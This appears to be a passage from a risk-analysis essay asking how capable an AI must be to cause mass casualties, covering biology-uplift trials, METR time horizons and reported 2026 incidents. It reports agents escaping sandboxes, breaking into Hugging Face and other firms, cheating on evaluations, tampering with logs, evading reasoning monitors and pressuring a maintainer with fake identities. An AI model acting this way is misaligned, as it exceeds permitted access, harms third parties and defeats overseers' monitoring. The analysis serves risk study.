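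The example is exaggerated, because copies that receive different inputs will not all behave alike. But unlike a disturbed co-pilot, a model can be copied. A company can run thousands of copies, and someday might run millions of human-level ones.

### Why so few people attempt mass murder

Few people try to cause mass death, which is puzzling if it takes only ordinary ability. Most people may lack the motive, or those who have it may lack the ability.

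Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that among 8 billion people, at least a handful will want to exterminate everyone. They also find that groups that wanted to destroy humanity have been far from able to do it. A lone individual would find it very hard to cause harm on that scale, and a group needs members who share the goal, which only a few ideologies are extreme enough to provide. The chapter *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes mass killing, the destruction of civilisation, apocalyptic war and human extinction as separate aims, and notes that many dangerous people hold only one of them.

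Amodei suggests that motive and ability may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Still, *Minimum Viable Exterminator* also suggests that too few people both lack the usual inhibitions and are able to carry out such a plan.

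The number of people who are both willing and able can be written as

dangerous people = N × m × a

where N is the population, m is the share who want to cause mass death, and a is the share of those who could do it. With invented figures of 8 billion people, a motive in one person per 10 million and the ability in one per 100,000 of those, there would be 800 people with the motive and an expected 0.008 with both. If an AI adviser raised the ability of the 800 to one in a hundred, eight people would have both.

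That is Amodei's fear, and it concerns misuse. He thinks the best objection is that people with the motive might still not act, because the process takes months and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. But he thinks this would be "very flimsy protection", since ideologically committed terrorists have shown plenty of patience.

An organisation that builds a misaligned AI gives it some ability and access, and accidentally gives it a harmful aim as well. How dangerous this is depends on whether people have been protected so far mainly by others' lack of motive or by their lack of ability. If it was mainly lack of motive, a misaligned system of ordinary ability could do something that many people could have done but never wanted to. If it was mainly lack of ability, a weak system would fail for the same reasons that Aum's scientists did.

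How capable a misaligned AI must be probably depends on the harm. Several hundred thousand people could crash an airliner, but there are only a handful of known or suspected cases of a pilot doing so on purpose. For harms of this kind, motive is scarce, and an AI with the same access would need very little capability. For biological attacks, both motive and capability seem to be scarce. Most trained biologists don't want to hurt anyone, and Aum wanted to kill people but could not make its biological weapons work.

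The historical record can't settle how much lack of intent and lack of know-how each help to prevent mass-casualty attacks. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several prominent Americans predicted after the Tokyo attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. A quarter of a century later, no such attack had come close to killing thousands of people. This could be because hardly anyone wanted to carry one out, or because many people did but none knew how.

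The rarity of murderers is also a poor guide to how often AI systems will have dangerous aims, because a misaligned system doesn't need to want anyone dead. The plant agent that turned down the cooling to save electricity was indifferent to the neighbours' safety. It resembles a careless manager, a far more common kind of person than a mass murderer. Neglect at the Bhopal plant killed at least twenty times as many people as the Germanwings co-pilot did.

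*Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In one, nearly every citizen has access to weapons that could destroy the planet. In the other, there is a single such weapon, and only a quarter of the population has access to it. The second world might not be safer if its citizens were violent or careless and the first world's were neither. Airlines have decades of evidence about how rarely pilots crash on purpose, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems in charge of dangerous equipment. Such a record would be hard to build because each new model may have different flaws from the last.

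## Systems that are expert in one field and weak in others

Aum Shinrikyo had money and members willing to kill, but its biological weapons failed partly because nobody in the cult was good enough at one kind of work. An AI system might be good at that work and very little else. If such a system could cause a catastrophe, or if a mediocre agent could do so with its help, the minimum capability needed would be well below general intelligence, meaning competence at most human mental tasks.

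### The Minimum Viable Exterminator

*Minimum Viable Exterminator* argues for a floor of this kind even for human extinction. It lists three abilities that an agent would need to kill everyone:

1. It can design a method of destroying humanity.
2. It can act in the real world to carry the method out, using other people and systems.
3. It can accept the destruction of humanity as a lasting goal.

The essay mainly argues that the first ability doesn't have to be general. A calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic but can't do anything else, and a program could be just as specialized in biology or chemistry. The second ability only has to be moderate, since the agent can get help. The third excludes systems that reliably refuse. The essay doesn't simply call this misalignment, because a system might be too misaligned to do what its user wants but still aligned enough not to do terrible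 things.

The essay's example resembles AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps. AutoGPT could write small programs but was much worse than a person at building whole software products. The imagined agent finds or builds a specialised neural network to design a weapon, then persuades people over the internet to make the weapon without revealing what it is for. The agent's goal might come from a fault in the model's alignment or from a user who bypassed its safeguards.

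If the agent finds the design network ready-made, the network is part of its access, not its capability. The agent therefore becomes more dangerous whenever someone releases a more powerful tool that it can use, even if its own skill stays the same. Some developers withhold details of their biological tools partly for this reason. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test of how well leading coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. The institute expects agents to improve at this task. An agent that could recreate the tools reliably would need only programming skill to obtain expertise in biology.

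Besides the difficulty of recruiting helpers, the author concedes that the argument assumes a tool able to design such a weapon could exist without superintelligence, and that people could then make the weapon in secret. The author, who is not an expert in the hard sciences, admits that this is much like assuming that a very small team of human experts could already do it in theory. It is also unclear whether any pathogen could kill everyone. The author puts the chance of success for a system below general intelligence at well under 1 per cent, and relies on a huge number of attempts to make up for that. The author also expects weaker systems to try and fail first, which might prompt governments to regulate autonomous agents.

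Some readers thought the three conditions were too strict. One commented that the system doesn't need to be an agent, act in the world or have any goal, as long as a person can use it to form a plan that leads to extinction. Another suggested that a sect might do the laboratory work, so the AI would only have to produce the design. In both cases the AI can be less capable, but only because people supply the motive and the labour. These are cases of misuse, and a catastrophe caused by misuse may require a much less capable AI than one caused by misalignment.

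### Narrow AI in an earlier classification

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) matches several dozen scenarios to different levels of AI power. It distinguishes narrow AI from "young AI", which is more capable than most people but not superintelligent, and from "mature AI", which has taken over the world. It counts only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a global catastrophe, so disasters like the one at Bhopal fall far below its threshold.

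They think narrow AI could be extremely dangerous if the one thing it does well can hurt people. Their main example is a computer virus with some AI in it, which could adapt itself to many types of machine and write convincing messages to trick people into installing it. But they don't think such a virus would cause extinction if it affected only one domain, such as military robots or civilian infrastructure. Extinction might take many viruses at about the same time, or one that could infect almost every computer, and its makers would probably have to design it to do as much damage as possible. If the viruses improved gradually, antivirus companies might keep up with them, or people could switch off the most vulnerable systems.

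Narrow AI might also give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority over all opponents to take complete control of the world. It might do this by speeding up weapons research, or by helping a nuclear power's secret service make better use of the forces and information it already has. Turchin and Denkenberger think this advantage would be much smaller than a superintelligent system's, and that the owner might still have to fight a war.

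Their classification also records whose actions lead to each catastrophe. The examples for existing narrow AI mostly involve human error, terrorism or reckless risk-taking. The first example of an AI that kills people in pursuit of its own goals appears only at the level of young AI. This suggests that the danger from narrow systems depends heavily on the people who use them. However, in 2018 "narrow AI" mostly meant programs that played games or drove cars, so the pattern may not hold for today's language-model agents.

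### Designing something dangerous

The evidence is strongest for the first of the three abilities. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that an AI drug-discovery model had listed about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules within hours. They did not make any of them. The model was expert in one field but could not plan or act. However, the toxicities were predictions, and the model could not check whether they were correct or whether anyone could make the molecules. A shortage of designs also does not seem to be what prevents most chemical attacks. Aum killed people with sarin, which chemists had discovered more than fifty years earlier.

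Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised models trained on genetic sequences to write complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses infect bacteria, not people. People had to do the laboratory work.

General-purpose language models have also become very good at answering written questions about biology. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has a 322-question test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test, novices using language models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent.

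*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, across eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did even better on their own, which suggests that the novices were not getting the best out of them. A user's lack of skill may therefore limit the danger from misuse, but it would not limit a misaligned system working on the same problems alone.

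### Carrying out the work in a laboratory

A model's good score on a written test doesn't show that anyone could follow its advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised controlled trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

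The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Its five tasks represented stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and received only safety training and a general introduction to language models. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

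The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues ran a survey alongside the trial, asking 47 experts in biosecurity or virology and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) what they expected.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
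|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted in the survey | 12% | 27% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, but so few people finished that the trial could also have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

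The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks. They chose this method after seeing the data, so its estimate deserves less weight than the main result. Language models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have slightly hindered people, made no difference or more than doubled their chances. For the three core tasks together, the highest plausible ratio was 2.35. Given the internet group's success rate, even at that ratio only about 15 per cent of novices with language models would have finished.

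There were some signs that language models helped. Participants who had them were more likely to complete 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But people who used the models more heavily did no better at this task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

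The trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials and not requiring anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It could also underestimate the danger, because it tested only novices using models from mid-2025. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, someone who helped run the trial says that it directly addressed only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do. Studying the threat from teams of experts trying to create something new would require a separate and much harder study.

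### Poor advice or unskilled hands

The participants may have failed because they lacked practical skill or because the models gave them bad advice. Better models could easily fix the bad advice but might do little about the lack of skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, used participants' notebooks and chat records to separate the two explanations.

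In the original analysis, 56 people in the language-model group appeared to have chosen the right materials for one core task, but only 12 succeeded (about 21 per cent). This made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. In the new analysis, only 29 people had used a workable plan in their final attempt, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the other participants might have failed even with a good plan. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

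Some SecureBio researchers, including Mak, think people trust the practical barrier too much. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which the trial's researchers had expected novices to find difficult without a teacher. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all the core tasks. Hindustan Times calls knowing why an experiment failed and how to fix it an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone, though it adds that language models are helping.

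No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using models from 2026. Better advice will probably help them somewhat, but the 2025 results don't show how much. Some defences work however good the advice is. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire, so even someone with an excellent plan might not be able to buy what they need.

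### What developers say about their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Anthropic made a stronger claim in June 2026 in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its report on the models' abilities and safety tests. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that it could make them considerably more capable. But the company judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons.

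These statements don't contradict the disappointing results for novices, because trained people know what to ask and are better at spotting wrong answers. Anthropic's 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports a test in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for biological tasks. Those with the model earned 64 per cent of the available marks, compared with 37 per cent for those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. If AI helps experts more than novices, it may make capable groups more dangerous well before it makes weak ones dangerous.

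A threshold based on how much a model helps its users measures misuse risk. It doesn't show whether the model would pursue a harmful project on its own or could finish one without a person in charge.

### From a malicious user to a misaligned system

To follow the same path, a misaligned system would have to replace everything the malicious user contributes, starting with the motive. The plant agent that turned down the cooling could have killed people through indifference, because the toxic gas was already there. Developing and releasing a weapon takes many deliberate steps, so a system is very unlikely to do it through indifference. It would need a goal that mass death would serve, and would have to pursue that goal for months. A design tool with a faulty objective might propose a dangerous molecule by accident, but a chemist would still have to make it, and routine safety tests would probably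 reveal the danger before many people were exposed.

The system would also have to hide its plan from its developer, its suppliers and the people doing the work. A human attacker can think in private, but a developer may be able to read everything an AI system writes. Helpers with more expertise could notice and correct more mistakes, but they are also more likely to realise what they are making and report it.

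Expertise in one field does not solve these problems. Suppose a system already has the motive and, to use invented figures, has a 1 in 10 chance of producing a workable design, a 1 in 20 chance of finding people to carry it out, and a 1 in 20 chance that they succeed before anyone stops them. Its overall chance is 1 in 4,000. If it were certain to produce a workable design, that would rise to 1 in 400. To raise it further, the system would have to become better at persuading people and managing a long project, and would then no longer be weak outside its own field.

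More access could have the same effect. If a company let the system run an automated laboratory and nobody reviewed its orders, the system might not need to recruit anyone. It would still have to get its materials past suppliers' checks and keep the project secret, but it could get much further without becoming any more capable.

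## What the language-model agents of 2026 have done

To carry out a secret project for months, an AI system would have to stay on course through a very long task without help. Researchers have measured part of this ability in language-model agents, which run a language model in a loop with tools so it can act as well as write text. More evidence comes from incidents in 2026 in which several companies' agents broke into the computers of real organisations, mostly during tests.

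### How long a task agents can complete

METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled people to attempt a large set of software tasks and records how long they take. Each agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which that chance is one half. In simplified form, the curve is

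P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person would need, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b reflects how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h were 16 hours and b were 1 (an invented value), the agent would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task, but a 99 per cent chance only on tasks of about ten minutes. In a secret project with many steps, a single mistake might expose the whole project, so the 99 per cent horizon could matter more than the 50 per cent one. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks.

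A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Recruiting accomplices and hiding a plan from a supervisor would both be very messy, and the tasks don't cover them.

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of the test's 228 tasks take people that long, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

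Cheating also made it hard for METR (2026) to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted these attempts as failures, it estimated a horizon of about 11 hours. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to more than a year. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust.

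On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of task that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

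The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

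Agents also do less well at real jobs. OpenAI reported that its agents independently completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. If success falls with task length along a curve like METR's, these figures imply a 50 per cent horizon of only about two hours, roughly a twentieth of a working week. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and may give agents harder ones as the models improve.

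Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do in practice. The research institute Epoch AI got similar results in its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch gave real work tasks to six models, including the two highest on its capability index, and that none met the standard it sets for employees.

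Evidence on whether agents could copy themselves without permission is older. In April 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests for this ability. The best of the five models it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could do many of the separate steps, such as renting computers, but the models struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long. AISI concluded that none of them was a credible threat, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old.

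### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill. The agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI says an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

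The agents were trying to get a good score. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet, but they found a way to exchange messages and eventually escaped. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that would work on every problem in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join in.

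About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and accessed private files and login details. The damage to Hugging Face was mostly exposed information and cleanup work.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The blogger Philipp Dubach, working from the company's report, dates the first recovered action to 9 July and the entry into production systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off the agent's access on 13 July, after it had taken more than 17,000 actions. The company published a warning on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of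 Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI could have acted sooner, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which lasted about four days, had been visible for about two months. OpenAI's technical report says that in May, agents used an internal system to communicate in unexpected ways, and that in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

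The outside investigation was also limited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They say that the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so they did not investigate the earlier signs.

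### Intrusions that went unnoticed

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, and four of the six involved the same organisation, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*.

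Anthropic's models were doing an exercise that required them to break into another machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the tests, had left the environment connected to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's infrastructure.

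The incidents happened between April and July, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), so Anthropic took up to about three months to find them. It might have taken much longer if OpenAI had not had a public disaster first.

The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists similar cases at other AI companies. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, which Google confirmed only in September, after a newspaper asked. Gemini guessed passwords at one company and found publicly exposed credentials for the other two. One of Meta's models hacked a company during a test that Irregular was running.

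On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public-facing portal with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information, and OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, 14 weeks later, and complained that OpenAI had been too slow to reveal it. By then OpenAI was contacting other organisations that its agents might have affected, and the number of these organisations soon passed 100.

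Many victims did not notice the intrusions. India's cybersecurity agency said in October that AI agents had read confidential records at Indian organisations, and that in every case the organisation learned of it from the AI company (Khaleej Times, *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says*, 2026). Outsiders can sometimes find such activity. The research lab Transluce reported a series of crude attempts in May and June to hack a Canadian government site. The attempts apparently failed, and Transluce could not confidently trace them to OpenAI.

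AISI's tests come closest to a controlled measurement of how often agents act without authorisation. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That is about 8 per cent, though with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 14 per cent. Anthropic's six cases in 141,006 runs come to about one in 23,500. The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. An agent can take an unauthorised action without breaking into anything, and most of Anthropic's runs may never have reached the internet.

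The software company WorkOS announced in November that an agent had copied customer records from its internal sales tool. A security researcher had said that the agent escaped from a sandbox during a hacking benchmark. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), the agent first got in on 25 October, and WorkOS noticed on 30 October, when the agent began retrieving records in bulk. Four gaps in the company's security had let it in.

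Agents can also do damage within the environment where they are supposed to work. In July 2025, the coding agent described in Apollo Research's playbook wiped a production database while helping a software investor build an application. The agent told him he couldn't recover the records, but he restored them.

### What kept the harm small

| Case | What the agents were trying to do | Access | Harm | Who noticed, and when |
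|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Score well on a hacking test | No direct internet connection, but they found a way out | Code run on 41 machines, private files exposed | Hugging Face, within about four days |
| Anthropic's tests, April to July 2026 | Find hidden text in a fictional network | Internet connection left open by mistake | Three organisations breached, malicious software on 15 systems | Anthropic, up to about three months later |
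| AISI's tests, 2026 | Complete test tasks | Live internet | Unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs | AISI, in its own study |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unclear; OpenAI called the actions unintended | Public-facing website | Portal entered, no personal data accessed | Announced after 14 weeks |
| WorkOS, October 2026 | Complete a hacking benchmark | Sales tool exposed to the internet | Customer records copied | WorkOS, after five days |
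| Wiped database, July 2025 | Build an application | Working access to live data | Records deleted, then restored | The user, soon afterwards |

None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone. The reason in each case affects how far a weaker or stronger agent could go.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face probably had enough skill to harm people. Agents that can find an unknown flaw and cooperate for days could presumably disrupt a poorly defended hospital, but doing so would not have raised their score. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and that it behaved somewhat cautiously. The target also limited the harm, because Hugging Face's machines hold data and models and don't control physical hazards, such as a toxic gas that must be kept cold. The agents also didn't have to survive on their own. They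 were running in OpenAI's test environment, and OpenAI could have switched them off at any time if it had understood what they were doing.

Luck seems to have played a larger part with Mythos 5's malicious package, because the model put it where anyone could install it and had no control over who did. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 of the machines that might install such a package controlled something dangerous. The chance that at least one of the 15 did would then be about 1 in 670. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 reached 8.5 million machines, of which about 850 would have controlled something dangerous at the same rate. Even then, the agent would have had to do something harmful with the equipment, and the plant's physical safeguards would have had to fail.

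The Medicare, WorkOS and database cases were mild mainly because of which systems the agents had reached. Entering a health statistics site, copying a customer list or deleting an application's records can't directly kill anyone. An agent no more capable than these could kill someone by behaving the same way in a system that sets drug doses.

Persistence is harder to judge. During an AISI test in the summer, Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a simulated network and retrieve some data. When its first attempts failed, it turned to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the person in charge into approving malware. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. An agent that keeps going like this would be much more dangerous inside a chemical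 plant than one that stops when an operator objects. Still, this was persistence at a single task, and it is weak evidence that an agent could keep up a plan for months. (Whether many short attempts could make up for that is a separate matter.)

Most of these agents ran on some of the most capable models in the world, so they are poor examples of weak AI. But some of what they did took little skill. Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its job was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to the police. So it appears that a model much less capable than the best ones could get into a careless organisation or interfere with a public service. To cause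 mass death, it would also need access to something lethal, which none of these agents is known to have had.

### Bad tests or bad models

Some critics think these incidents reveal more about careless companies than about AI. The Associated Press notes the argument that many of the hacks resulted from security lapses by the developers. This fits most of the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta well, because testers had asked a model to hack something and accidentally left it connected to the internet. The model could have attacked a real company without any secret goal, simply because it mistook the company for part of the exercise or disregarded the difference. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit what its models will do. If this is the whole explanation, better test environments would prevent most such incidents.

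The Hugging Face break-in is harder to blame on a badly configured network. Tom's Guide points out that OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection and worked around the restrictions. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The company had designed a test of skill, and its agents pursued the score by methods it had not intended and would have forbidden. Mythos 5's persistence is also hard to blame on the network, since Anthropic had told the model that the people were real.

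The critics are right that a hacking test is a poor guide to ordinary use. The agents had instructions to break into computers, and most agents in offices don't, so these cases can't show how often a customer-service agent will attack something. They are still relevant to how capable a dangerous system must be, even though the connections were misconfigured. An agent that copies a company's records does the same harm whether the test or the model was at fault. An open connection is a form of access, and companies that specialise in AI safety and security gave it to their most capable models by mistake. Less careful organisations will probably make similar mistakes with weaker models.

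### How evaluators and developers rate the danger

METR wrote in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it didn't think the model could fully automate AI research. It focused on testing capability because it considers capability, for now, "a more important limiting factor for catastrophic loss-of-control risk" than alignment. METR relies mainly on an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the skill to cause the harm, whatever its goals.

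Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassured METR. The model cheated and sometimes hid its misconduct, but the misconduct was fairly overt overall, and OpenAI caught it and shared the details. METR reasoned that more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power, would probably have come to light too. It would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says they did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

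That judgement dates from late June. If time horizons have kept doubling every 3.6 months, they were about 2.6 times as long by late November. In September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour. Developers' danger ratings have also risen. OpenAI rates its later release, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and High, the level below, for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement. The blogger TheZvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes these ratings and two other findings from the company's safety report. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings weaken METR's reassurance, which depended on misbehaviour being easy to see.

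A second METR report, published on 5 November, found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People were still in charge of the research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

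Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of a government overthrow that soon an outlier view, and says that most people who share these fears expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. The systems she expects to overpower humanity are ones that might emerge after AI has sped up its own development. They would be far more capable than the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so her fear doesn't depend on weak systems being able to cause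 a catastrophe.

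## Whether many attempts can make up for low ability

An agent that almost always fails at a dangerous task might still succeed once if enough copies try. Copies of a cheap model cost little to run, so one agent's failure in a test may not show that the model is safe.

### The billion-sided die

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

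P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*Minimum Viable Exterminator* relies on this reasoning for its claim about human extinction, and compares the attempts to rolling a billion-sided die 100 million times. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the formula gives about a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one of 100 million attempts succeeds, which the essay rounds to 10. With a billion attempts, the chance would be 63 per cent.

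The arithmetic is correct, but the essay gives little evidence that there would be 100 million attempts. It cites AutoGPT's 135,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and predicts that hundreds of thousands of copies of such programs will be running within about five years. If 200,000 copies made one attempt each, the chance of a success would be only about 1 in 5,000. Nearly all of those copies would be doing something harmless, such as writing code, and a copy makes an attempt only if it has a goal that mass death would serve and acts on it.

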